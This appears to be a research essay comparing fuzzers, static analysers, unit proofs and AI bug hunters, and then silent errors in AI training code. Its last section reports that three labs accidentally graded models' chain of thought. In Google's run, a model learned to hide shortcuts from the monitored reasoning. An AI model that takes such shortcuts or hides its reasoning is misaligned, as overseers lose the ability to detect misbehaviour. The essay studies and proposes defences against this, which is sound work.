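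AI agents weaken the objection about expertise, since people with less training can now produce proofs. Donaldson had never used Lean before completing a sizeable proof with AI help. But developers still choose to verify programs whose correct behaviour they can define. For example, a compiler should preserve a program's meaning, and decompression should undo compression. It is much less clear what to prove about a confusing menu or a poor default setting. Of the 633 TypeScript bugs described earlier, 248 were in user interfaces, build tools or configuration, where a formal specification would often be hard to write or would take more effort than the bug justifies.

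Some AI software has a clear specification. Donaldson and colleagues are trying to verify the programs that run language models for users. The correct output of these programs is a mathematical function of the model's weights and the preceding text. A proof would show that the programs compute this function correctly, but not that the model behaves as its developers intend.

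## General and dedicated methods compared on the same code

The fairest way to compare general-purpose tools with dedicated methods is to use both on the same code, but few researchers have done so.

### Fuzzers and static analysers on 112 known bugs

Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, ran 13 fuzzers and five static analysers on seven open-source C and C++ programs, including OpenSSL and the database SQLite. The programs contained 112 known security bugs, mostly memory errors. These came from Magma, a collection whose makers put previously fixed bugs back into newer versions of the programs.

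Most modern fuzzers start from a few sample inputs, change them at random, and keep any input that makes the program run code it hasn't run before. Somebody first has to write a harness, a short piece of code that passes each input to the part of the program under test. Magma supplied the harnesses and recorded whenever a fuzzer triggered one of the bugs, even if the program kept running normally. Developers who fuzz their own code don't have this help, so the test favoured the fuzzers. Each fuzzer had ten 48-hour runs.

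Hassler and colleagues first counted a bug as detected if an analyser reported a similar kind of fault in the affected function. They then read all 424 reports in the affected functions and found that only 35 described the bug well enough for a reviewer to recognise it.

| Which tools found the bug | Automatic matching | After the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers only | 33 | 41 |
| Analysers only | 30 | 10 |
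| Both | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 39 | 59 |

The fuzzers found 43 of the 112 bugs (38%), and the analysers found 12 (11%). The analysers found some of those 12 partly by luck. For example, Flawfinder warns about every call to `memcpy`, a function that copies memory, whether or not the call is safe, and one of those calls happened to have a real bug.

The collection may also favour fuzzers because it contains only bugs that people had already found and reported. If fuzzers exposed many of those bugs originally, they would be likely to find them again.

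The fuzzers found 43 of the 112 bugs and the analysers found 12. Only 2 bugs appear in both sets, which Hassler and colleagues describe as almost disjoint. The overlap is small mainly because both groups miss most bugs. If their successes were unrelated, they would share about 43 × 12 / 112 = 4.6 bugs, and chance could account for the difference between 4.6 and 2. A team that already used all the fuzzers would still find ten more bugs by adding the analysers.

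Six of those ten bugs were in code that no fuzzer reached. For the other four, at least one fuzzer ran the faulty code but never produced the conditions that trigger the bug. Adding more fuzzers helped little, since the best one, AFL++, found 37 bugs alone and the other 12 added six.

### The time to read 13,000 warnings

The analysers issued 44,332 reports on the seven programs. Nobody knows how many were false, because some may describe real bugs outside the collection. In the hand check, each researcher took about 20 hours to judge 525 pairs of report and bug, or a little over two minutes per pair. At that speed, one person would need about 500 hours to read the 13,092 reports from CodeQL, the best of the analysers. CodeQL found eight of the known bugs, which works out to about 60 hours of reading for each known bug found.

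Hassler and colleagues switched on every security check, but they estimate that turning off CodeQL's arithmetic checks would more than halve its reports while missing few real bugs. They also suggest running the tool only on new or changed code, as Facebook did with Infer.

Fuzzers used far more electricity. AFL++ used about 58.5 cents' worth per bug, compared with 0.4 cents for CodeQL using the automatic matching, or about 1.6 cents using the eight bugs from the hand check. These amounts are trivial compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. The larger costs of fuzzing come from the time spent writing the harness and tracing each crash to its cause, which the study did not measure.

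Many important projects don't use both fuzzers and analysers. Hassler and colleagues examined 57 critical open-source projects on GitHub and found that 21 used both, 23 used one and 13 used neither.

### Proofs of one function at a time

A unit proof is a much smaller undertaking than the full correctness proofs of seL4 or CompCert. It checks a single function, together with some of the functions it calls, usually for memory errors alone. The programmer writes a short harness that describes the inputs the function might receive:

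```c
void harness(void) {
    size_t len;
    __CPROVER_assume(len <= 1500);
    uint8_t *packet = malloc(len);
    __CPROVER_assume(packet != NULL);
    parse_packet(packet, len);
}
```

The program never gives `len` a value, so the checker covers every value up to 1,500. It translates the function into a logical formula and searches for a packet that would make the function read or write outside its memory. If no such packet exists, the function is safe for all these inputs. The technique is called bounded model checking because the checker follows each loop only a fixed number of times.

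Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, wrote 73 unit proofs for FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT, four operating systems used in small devices. One researcher chose functions with known memory defects and reintroduced 89 of those defects. The others wrote the proofs knowing that the functions had contained defects, but not what the defects were.

The proofs exposed 66 of the 89 defects (74%). Another eight appeared once the researchers raised the checker's limits or included more code. For example, one defect needed a text of 32 characters, but the limit had been 20. The checker ran out of memory on ten of the 15 that remained hidden. The proofs also exposed 19 new defects, mostly reads outside the permitted memory. By publication, developers had fixed five of these and were still investigating the rest.

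The median proof took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run, and covered 185 lines of code. The writing times come from the last 21 proofs, which the team wrote after practising on the other 52, so a beginner would be slower. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, reported that a new engineer needed a month to verify 1,500 lines this way. Amusuo and colleagues tried AI models for the work and found them weak, but that finding is almost certainly out of date now that agents write much harder proofs.

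Amusuo and colleagues didn't run a fuzzer or an analyser on the same functions, so the 74% doesn't show that unit proofs are twice as good as fuzzing. They chose this kind of software partly because it is hard to fuzz. Many of the defects were missing input checks, which the researchers recreated by deleting the checks, and a tool that considers every input is well suited to finding those. The 19 new defects are better evidence of practical value, because nobody had planted them and they were in code that its developers already maintained.

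A unit proof can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the checker reports an error that seems to come from an impossible input, the programmer adds an assumption to rule that input out. If the rest of the program can produce that input, the assumption hides a real defect. FreeRTOS's own engineers had already written unit proofs, and one proof fixed the length of a packet at an invalid value. The function rejected the packet early, so the proof covered only 11% of the code it was supposed to check. Measuring coverage, as teams routinely do for tests, would have exposed the mistake.

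### Proof and testing in a naval helicopter system

*Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) compared proof with testing on a single project, SHOLIS, a British system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters. The project took 19 person-years. The developers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the code in SPARK, a restricted form of the language Ada designed for proof. They proved properties of both and also tested the system thoroughly.

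| Activity | Share of all faults found | Share of all effort | Person-days per fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the specification | 16% | 2.5% | 2 |
| Tests of the whole system | 21.5% | 9.5% | 6 |
| Proofs about the code | 5.5% | 4% | 9 |
| Tests of single units | 16% | 25% | 20 |

The percentages come from a 1999 paper by King and others on the project. The last column is a rough calculation from the project's total of 330 faults, assuming 220 working days a year. By this measure, unit testing took ten times as much effort per fault as proofs about the specification.

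The order of the work accounts for some of the difference. The specification proofs came first, when there were more faults left to find. The code proofs were at a disadvantage because the developers had already done much of the unit testing, but the proofs still took less than half as much effort per fault as the unit tests.

A fairer comparison within the project is between the engineers who wrote proofs about the specification and an independent team that wrote test cases from it at the same time, with similar effort. The engineers writing proofs found 50 faults in the specification, and the team writing tests found four. The second team's main job was to produce tests, which found more faults later, but a gap this large still suggests that proof is a good way to find mistakes in a specification.

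Most of the specification faults that King and colleagues classified were contradictions, missing cases or similar gaps. In six cases, however, the specification was consistent but described the wrong behaviour. The proofs succeeded because a proof can't reveal this kind of defect. The engineers noticed the defects because writing the proofs required them to study the specification closely. If an AI agent writes the proof and nobody studies the specification, the team may lose this benefit.

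Testing found some faults that the proofs could not. The proof tools missed errors in two small but critical calculations because they couldn't handle rounding precisely. Tests of the whole system often exposed faults in the original requirements.

Three of the four people who wrote the paper worked for the company that built the software and owned the SPARK tools, and the paper did not compare how serious the faults were. Its costs are also a poor guide today, because computers are far faster and AI agents write both tests and proofs. Checking a specification before writing the code is probably still as valuable, because an early correction still means changing one document instead of a finished program.

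### Analysers, tests and review in older Java projects

The study by Wagner and colleagues, whose totals appeared in the first section, is also dated. It covered four business systems at the phone company O2 Germany and a text editor written by students. Of the three analysers' warnings, 31% were false for PMD, 47% for FindBugs and 96% for QJ Pro. FindBugs gave four warnings about ignored results, all of them correct. QJ Pro gave 693 such warnings and found the same number of real cases.

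The same rule could also work well on one project and badly on another. FindBugs has a rule that flags database connections a program opens but never closes. The rule's warnings were all correct on two of the projects, but on a third it gave 46 false alarms, probably because the programmers had organised their code in a way the rule wasn't designed to handle. An average false-alarm rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate a particular team will get.

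These rates are weak evidence about current analysers. The lack of overlap between analysers and tests has held up better, since Hassler and colleagues found something similar with other tools and another language. But the tests exposed defects in only two of the five projects, which left few chances for an overlap. The other three were probably too mature for ordinary tests to find much.

### AI models as bug hunters

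AI reviewers comment on changes as programmers make them, but a model can also search an entire program for old bugs. In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a two-year competition for systems that find and repair bugs without human help. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 bugs, 40 in C code and 23 in Java (Zhang, Park and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand so that the models could not have seen them in training.

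Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted bugs (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems also found 18 real bugs. By March 2026, the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities in real software in a follow-up programme, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

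The results don't show how much of this was due to AI, because every team also ran fuzzers. In most of the systems, the models and fuzzers helped each other. A model read the code, picked out suspicious places and wrote short scripts that generated inputs for the fuzzer. Even an input that didn't trigger a bug could give the fuzzer a better starting point. Two teams relied on fuzzing alone to trigger the bugs and used models mainly for supporting work.

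The competition also suited fuzzers. The programs came with harnesses, and a system got credit for finding a bug only if it supplied an input that made the program crash or behave abnormally. This rule excluded most false alarms, but also most silent errors. The scoring was lenient about other mistakes, such as faulty repairs. If half of a team's submissions on a challenge were wrong, the team lost only about 6% of its score for that challenge.

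DARPA's average cost of $152 is for each successful submission, not each bug. Several teams could submit the same bug, and a bug and its repair counted separately. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models and the rest on ordinary computing. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different bugs, planted and real. One team working alone would have spent far less, but probably found fewer bugs. Neither average includes the two years of work on the systems.

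Later models are much stronger. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Most of these bugs had presumably been there for some time, so the increase doesn't mean that the software was getting worse.

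The increase doesn't show how much better Mythos was at finding bugs, either. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs with the same budget. Epoch AI concluded that the improvement on a fixed budget was unclear. It found better evidence that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which bugs were serious.

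Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is one of the few cases where several tools searched the same code. Its developers had already used several AI scanners before Mythos, which found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos found more than the earlier tools had. But Mythos searched last, after the other tools had helped remove the easier bugs, and the code proofs in SHOLIS had the same disadvantage. A fair comparison would require running each tool on the original code.

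Four of the five reports were wrong, but the developers were pleased with the small number of false alarms. Checking five reports takes little time, while checking CodeQL's 13,092 would take months. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users still needed people to direct the models and confirm their findings. Models have improved since then, so they probably need less checking now.

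### What it costs to find a defect

| Method | Defects found | Overlap with other methods | False alarms | Cost per defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers (Hassler and colleagues) | 43 of 112 | 2 shared with analysers | Practically none | 58.5 cents of electricity (AFL++); labour not measured |
| Analysers (Hassler and colleagues) | 12 of 112 | 2 shared with fuzzers | Not known; 44,332 reports | About 60 hours of reading (CodeQL, calculated) |
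| Unit proofs (Amusuo and colleagues) | 66 of 89, plus 19 new | Not measured | Not reported | About 5.6 hours per new defect (calculated) |
| Analysers (Wagner and colleagues) | 585 of 769 | None with tests | Two thirds of warnings | Not measured |
| Proofs about a specification (King and colleagues) | 16% of 330 | Not measured | Not reported | About 2 days |
| Unit tests (King and colleagues) | 16% of 330 | Not measured | Not reported | About 20 days |
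| AI systems with fuzzers (DARPA) | 54 of 63, plus 18 real | Not measured | Not reported | About $5,000 |
| Claude Mythos on curl (Epoch AI) | 1 new | Not measured | 4 of 5 reports | Not reported |

The figure for unit proofs assumes that each of the 73 proofs took 87 minutes, the average for those that were timed, for a total of 106 hours. The figure is probably too low for ordinary code, because the researchers chose functions with past defects, and such functions may well contain more.

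The costs can't be ranked against each other because some are measured in electricity, some in people's time and one in cloud computing. Comparisons within a study are safer. On the same C and C++ programs, fuzzers found more than three times as many bugs as analysers and produced far fewer reports to read. In the same helicopter project, proofs about the specification found faults with much less effort than unit tests did. A team writing C could reasonably start with a fuzzer, use an analyser only on new code, and write unit proofs for the functions that handle external data.

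This advice mostly concerns memory errors and crashes. Only the two older studies recorded many defects of other kinds. Wagner and colleagues counted 26 that made a program do the wrong thing without crashing, such as returning a wrong result. The analysers found 4 of these, the tests 9 and the review 13. Three developers did the review in a meeting, without preparing, and covered only about 3,000 of the 123,000 lines of code.

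## Errors in AI training code and what catches them

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how the company trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a positive tone. People compared samples of GPT-2's writing, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the training program rewarded GPT-2 for text with higher predicted ratings. While reorganising the code, the developers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of this reward, so one run trained GPT-2 towards a negative tone instead. They had told the raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so such text now earned the highest reward, and GPT-2 quickly learned to write nothing else. The developers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

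A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, which people spot at once. This one didn't, because of a second term in the formula. Training programs of this kind don't maximise the predicted rating $r$ alone, since the model could then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

$$R = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

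Here $y$ is a piece of text, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives it, $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the sign of the whole formula flips, the program rewards drift from the original model and the text becomes incoherent. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. OpenAI's account doesn't include the faulty line, but it is consistent with two reversals that cancelled out for the penalty and left only the rating reversed. The penalty then kept the text fluent while the program searched for the worst possible rating.

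We can only infer which everyday tool could have caught this. A type checker would very likely have missed the reversed sign, as explained earlier. A reviewer had a better chance, because reorganising code shouldn't change its results and the mistake was probably visible in the changed lines. The surest safeguard would have been a short test that scores one cheerful passage and one explicit passage and fails if the explicit one scores higher. OpenAI suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. A rater who saw the samples could then have stopped the run.

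### Why training carries on

In a training program, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the loss, which measures how far the model is from its target. The optimiser works equally well when the code sets the wrong target, so a falling loss shows only that the model is getting better at whatever the code measures.

This loop, written with the popular library PyTorch, contains a common mistake:

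```python
for batch in batches:
    loss = compute_loss(model, batch)
    loss.backward()
    optimizer.step()
```

The third line calculates a gradient for each parameter, which determines the direction in which the optimiser moves it. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the previous ones, so the loop should also call `optimizer.zero_grad()` to clear them. If the first batch gives a parameter a gradient of 2 and the second gives −1, the second step should use −1, but it uses 2 − 1 = 1 and moves the parameter the wrong way. The program doesn't crash, and the loss may still fall, because gradients from different batches often point in similar directions. The code has no type errors, so a type checker wouldn't catch the mistake. An analyser easily could, but only if somebody had written a rule for this library.

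### Sixty-one problems in training new models

The most detailed recent count of such faults comes from Amazon. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that tests each part of a training run separately, from the input data to the finished model. In September and October 2026, they used it on 13 combinations of five newly released models and three training frameworks (the software that spreads training over many processors). They found 61 problems, 32 of them silent.

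| What went wrong | Problems | Silent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text differed from the official format | 12 | 11 | The loss ignored the marker that ends a reply, so the model did not learn to stop |
| Layers failed under some settings | 14 | 6 | Some weights received eight times their proper gradient |
| Failures depended on text length | 9 | 1 | A long document exhausted the memory at the second step |
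| The optimiser lost or misapplied updates | 7 | 4 | Rounding erased most of the changes to the weights |
| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 | The optimiser forgot how many steps it had taken |
| Conversion between file formats changed the model | 10 | 5 | Loading swapped the rows and columns of some matrices |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 | Every processor looked busy, but the first step never finished |

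The rounding fault arose because the program saved memory by storing each weight in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart. A typical update is about the size of the optimiser's learning rate, 0.000005, which is less than a tenth of that gap, so the new weight rounds back to the old one. Among the weights that Wen and colleagues sampled, 92% of those that should have changed in a step did not, though the loss looked normal.

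The swapped matrices affected gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Because the matrices were square, swapping their rows and columns did not change their shape, so a check of their dimensions could not detect the error. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, which is worse than the roughly 12 that random guessing would give for a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens (the units of text that the model predicts). But the optimiser began to repair the damage, the loss fell, and the run passed the tests for following its recipe and training stably. Anyone who knew the expected starting loss would have seen the fault immediately.

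At least 16 of the 32 silent problems were in runs that passed these whole-run tests. The tests found 21 problems first, but only one of those was silent. Tests that compared a single part of the run with an independent reference found 29 of the silent ones first. For example, one test runs a single training step in the framework, runs the same step in the model's official code, and calculates the relative error in the gradients:

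$$s = \frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}$$

Two correct programs can produce slightly different results because of rounding. Wen and colleagues measured how much the error varied from run to run and with the precision of the numbers, then set the threshold at four times the larger of the two variations. In the runs they examined without a known defect, the error never exceeded 3.44 times that variation. In those that failed because of a known defect, it was at least 4.35 times. The threshold separates the two groups only narrowly, and a subtler defect could go undetected.

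Amazon's team counted the successes of a system it had built itself, and nobody knows how many faults the system missed. Support for newly released models is also likely to have more faults than code that people have used for years. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because the team could point to an exact mismatch with an official file, a saved state or a recalculated value for most of the silent faults.

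The study also provides a little evidence about code review. An AI agent read the frameworks' code while setting up the tests, and at most four of the 61 problems were first discovered this way, including the swapped matrices. The agent wasn't mainly looking for bugs at that point, so a dedicated AI reviewer would probably have found more.

### Learning the rules from correct runs

Plumbline needs a trusted reference for each part. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the OSDI systems conference in 2025, instead infers its rules from programs that already work. It records which library functions a correct training program calls and how its variables change, then looks for invariants, which are relations that hold throughout the recording. It checks a new program against these invariants while that program runs. For the faulty loop above, one invariant would be that `zero_grad`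 runs between one `backward` and the next. The loop breaks that rule on its second batch, long before anyone could notice a poor result.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors, most of them in distributed training, compilers and frameworks. Gwardys (2026) reports in *torchtest2* that it detected 18, all within one iteration of the training loop. People had already diagnosed these errors, and TrainCheck needs a correct program to learn from. If that program has the same fault as the new one, the fault becomes part of the rule TrainCheck learns. TrainCheck might also miss a reversed reward, because the program would still call the same functions in the same order, but this is a guess, since the test did not include such a case.

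Gwardys built a tool for an earlier stage, before a developer trains a new model. It runs 18 checks on a single batch of data and usually takes about a second. One check replaces the first item in the batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the results for the other items change. They shouldn't, because a model that classifies photographs should classify each one independently of the others in the batch.

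This check exposed a bug in GCViT, an image model in a widely used library. The code should have repeated each image's information in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, but it produced 1, 2, 1, 2, so parts of one image received information from another. The model's predictions therefore depended on which images were processed together. Both lists have the same length and type, and the model's loss and accuracy curves would not have revealed the bug.

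In a broader test, Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 191 models that had not been used to develop the tool. The tool detected 78% of the bugs. A set of simpler checks from 2019 detected 40%, and monitoring a short training run detected 48%. The popular check that a model can memorise a single batch detected only 22%, because most of the planted bugs don't stop the loss from falling. The tool also reported failures in 11 of the 191 models when they had no planted bugs, but some of these reports were correct. For example, three models didn't use an input they were supposed to use.

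The tool was much less useful on real errors. TrainCheck's developers had published 18 of their 20 errors, and Gwardys judged that no check on an untrained model could catch 15 of them. These 15 included data lost in transfers between processors, compiler bugs and a missing `zero_grad`. Gwardys could recreate two of the other three, and the tool gave a warning for both. A check on an untrained model could catch three of nine silent PyTorch bugs from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and the tool flagged all three.

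The difference between 78% and 3 in 18 is partly due to the choice of errors. TrainCheck monitors programs as they train, so its developers collected errors that appear during training. But in the Stack Overflow bugs too, the model itself is often correct, and the fault is in the data, the training loop or the underlying software.

### Bugs in the software underneath

A training loop may take only a few dozen lines of code, but it runs on libraries with millions. In *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023) ran five static analysers on 410 known security bugs in four such libraries, including PyTorch and TensorFlow. The analysers found six, or 1.5%, which is even lower than the 4.5% of ordinary Java bugs that analysers found in the earlier test. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 0.01%, apparently because a percent sign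 was mistakenly added to the fraction 0.01.

To detect one memory error in TensorFlow, for example, an analyser would have to understand the library's own checking commands and follow a value from the user's program deep into the library. Two of the five tools only search the text for risky function names, so newer analysers may do better. They are unlikely to do better on silent training errors, because most of these errors don't break any general rule about code.

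*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) classified 308 fixed bugs from three frameworks for large language models. The most common symptoms were crashes, wrong behaviour and failures to build the software. One bug made the program keep loading the same prompts instead of new ones, without raising an error.

Almost half of the fixes (48%) changed no more than ten lines. Even a small fix can take a long time to find, because the symptom often appears far from the cause and a developer may need many processors to reproduce it. The sample underrepresents silent errors because it contains only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed. It also gives little information about Megatron-LM, one of the three frameworks, which accounted for only nine of the bugs.

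Another source of silent errors is PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a model's code to make it faster. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 116 bugs that made compiled models give wrong results without warning. One prevented the language model OLMo from training properly. Five existing fuzzers together detected 33.8% of the bugs in the paper's benchmark. They found none of the bugs that arose when the compiler misread the structure of the user's model, because they don't generate the kind of code that triggers those bugs.

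As with `late_mean`, a fuzzer needs a rule for recognising a wrong answer. A common substitute is to run the same calculation on two kinds of processor and compare the results. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report finding 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch. This comparison would have missed 96% of them, and almost three quarters had been there for more than three years.

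TransFuzz uses a language model to read an old bug report, look for functions that do a similar job, and write a test for each that checks for the right answer. It is designed to find bugs that other fuzzers overlook, so the 96% figure doesn't apply to silent bugs in general. But the figure shows why years of ordinary fuzzing can miss so many of them.

### When the reward depends on the model's reasoning

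Three AI companies have reported a different kind of error in their own training code. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. Developers read it for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a test, so they try to keep it away from the reward function, the code that scores the model's attempts during training. A model that loses reward for admitting to a shortcut may learn to keep taking it without admitting it.

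Anthropic made this mistake with Claude Mythos Preview, exposing the reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes (attempts at a task), according to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). The same technical error affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through several training runs. A separate error in Opus 4.6 had already exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that discovering the first error should have led the company to prevent the second. Redwood also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not depend much on reading the reasoning, so protecting it wasn't a top priority.

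It is unclear how much harm the error did. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models reveal considerably less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, but he thinks these accidents are not the main reason. Another likely cause is that Claude sometimes thinks in the answer itself, where training can legitimately reward or penalise that thinking, and the effect spreads to its separate reasoning.

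OpenAI found similar errors in its own past training after it built an automatic system to search for them. In the case of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a language model that graded the attempts could see the reasoning in 1.5% of them. The company's account, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, reports no clear loss in how well people can monitor the reasoning, but doesn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. (RL is reinforcement learning, or training by reward.)

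OpenAI shared a draft with outsiders at Redwood Research, who published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's main evidence was that graders that could see the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and that a general measure of how informative the reasoning is stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern that news of the error would otherwise have caused, and estimated a chance of around 3% that the error had taught the models to hide signs of misaligned goals, or something similarly worrying.

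The remaining concern is rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review's figure is ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The average scores and the general measure would hardly change, but the model might learn never to mention such a wish.

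The comparison of graders was also not very precise. One informed person estimates that two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, which would hide a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning. The reviewer calculates that if training used ten trillion tokens, a 1% effect on 1.5% of them would involve 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI didn't publish the amount of training, which would help others check these estimates. In OpenAI's experiments, larger numbers of affected samples left several features of the reasoning unchanged, but rare confessions were not among them.

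The clearest measurement of harm comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end (Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

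Over the same period, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that shortcuts were becoming less common. If the signs in the solutions rose in proportion to the true number of shortcuts, the number that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 = 4.1).

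Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, and the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change. However, the run was small and not part of any released model. The penalty also targeted shortcuts directly, so its effect may be much larger than that of a grader that happened to receive some reasoning while scoring something else.

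### Reading a hundred random samples

Redwood Research suggests a simple audit in which somebody reads 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received. If a share $p$ of episodes is exposed and the auditor draws $n$ episodes independently, the chance that the sample includes at least one exposed episode is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For an exposure of 8% and 100 samples, this is $1-0.92^{100}$, or 99.98%.

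| Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Anthropic's later error) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for Anthropic's earlier error) | 1% | about 30,000 |

The auditor must also recognise the problem. With 8% of episodes exposed, an auditor who overlooked half of the exposed ones would still have a 98% chance of finding at least one. But an auditor who had never been told to keep the reasoning out might see all eight or so and not realise that anything was wrong. Redwood raises this possibility because Anthropic seems to have been unclear about the goal in the past.

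The samples also have to cover all of training. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Redwood's article, the 8% came from operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks, so an auditor who drew all 100 samples from programming tasks would have found nothing.

Uneven exposure can also make an error easier to find, if the auditor knows where to look. Suppose the earlier error affected 0.01% of all episodes, all in the last 1% of training. The rate there would be 1%, so 100 episodes sampled from that part would have a 63% chance of including an affected one. Redwood suggests giving extra attention to influential stages like this.

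If none of the 100 samples contains any reasoning, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of episodes are exposed. In a hypothetical run of ten million episodes, almost 300,000 could still be exposed.

Redwood estimates that one person would have needed a few hours to notice the 8% error once it was in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. These are speculative estimates by outsiders, but even ten times as much work would be small for a company that trains models on this scale.

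### Changing the reasoning to see whether the reward changes

Redwood's other proposal doesn't depend on anyone reading the samples. A program takes a finished episode, replaces the reasoning, leaves everything else alone, and calculates the reward again:

```python
def reward_uses_reasoning(episode, reward, other_reasoning):
    altered = replace(episode, reasoning=other_reasoning)
    return reward(altered) != reward(episode)
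```

If the reward changes, the reward function must have had access to the reasoning. The check that exposed the bug in GCViT used the same idea, replacing one image to see whether the results for the others changed. The reward check is automatic, so a team can run it on every kind of task, including new ones, before training begins.

If the reward comes from ordinary code, such as a set of tests that the model's program must pass, any difference between the scores with and without the reasoning proves a leak. A language model used as a grader may give different scores to the same text, so the team has to compare averages. Suppose that a grader scores out of ten and that repeated scores for the same episode have a standard deviation of 0.5. If seeing the reasoning moves the average score by 0.05, the team needs about 800 pairs of scores for the difference to reach twice its standard error.

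Redwood's review of the OpenAI case describes a hypothetical weaker leak, in which the reasoning moves the score by one point only 1% of the time. The average shift is then 0.01, and the same standard requires about 20,000 pairs. A team could avoid needing so many pairs by putting a unique random word in the reasoning and searching for it in the text the grader receives. This would detect access even if the reasoning had not affected the score.

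A grader that ignores most reasoning but penalises any mention of cheating would pass the test if both versions of the reasoning were harmless. It would be safer to include some replacements that admit to misbehaviour, since developers most want to protect passages like these.

### Could everyday tools have caught these errors?

The accounts of the three companies' errors don't include the faulty code, so the answer has to be inferred from what each tool can do.

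An ordinary type checker would probably have accepted all three. In Python, a model's reasoning and its answer are both text, and a function that accepts text will accept either. But a team can declare them as different types:

```python
Reasoning = NewType("Reasoning", str)
Answer = NewType("Answer", str)

def reward(answer: Answer) -> float: ...

reward(reasoning)            # rejected
reward(reasoning + answer)   # rejected
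```

The checker now rejects code that directly passes the reasoning to the reward function, whether alone or joined to the answer. A programmer could still bypass the check by labelling the combined text as an `Answer`, and the protection would also be lost if the text passed through a file or another program first. In Google's case, declaring the penalty in the same way might have exposed the mistake, if the penalty was meant to apply only to the model's answers.

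A static analyser could track the model's reasoning through the program, much as Facebook's Zoncolan tracks untrusted data to a sensitive operation. It would need a custom rule that named the reasoning as the source and the reward function as the forbidden destination. Large training systems also tend to be split across many programs, and an analyser can easily lose track of data that passes between them.

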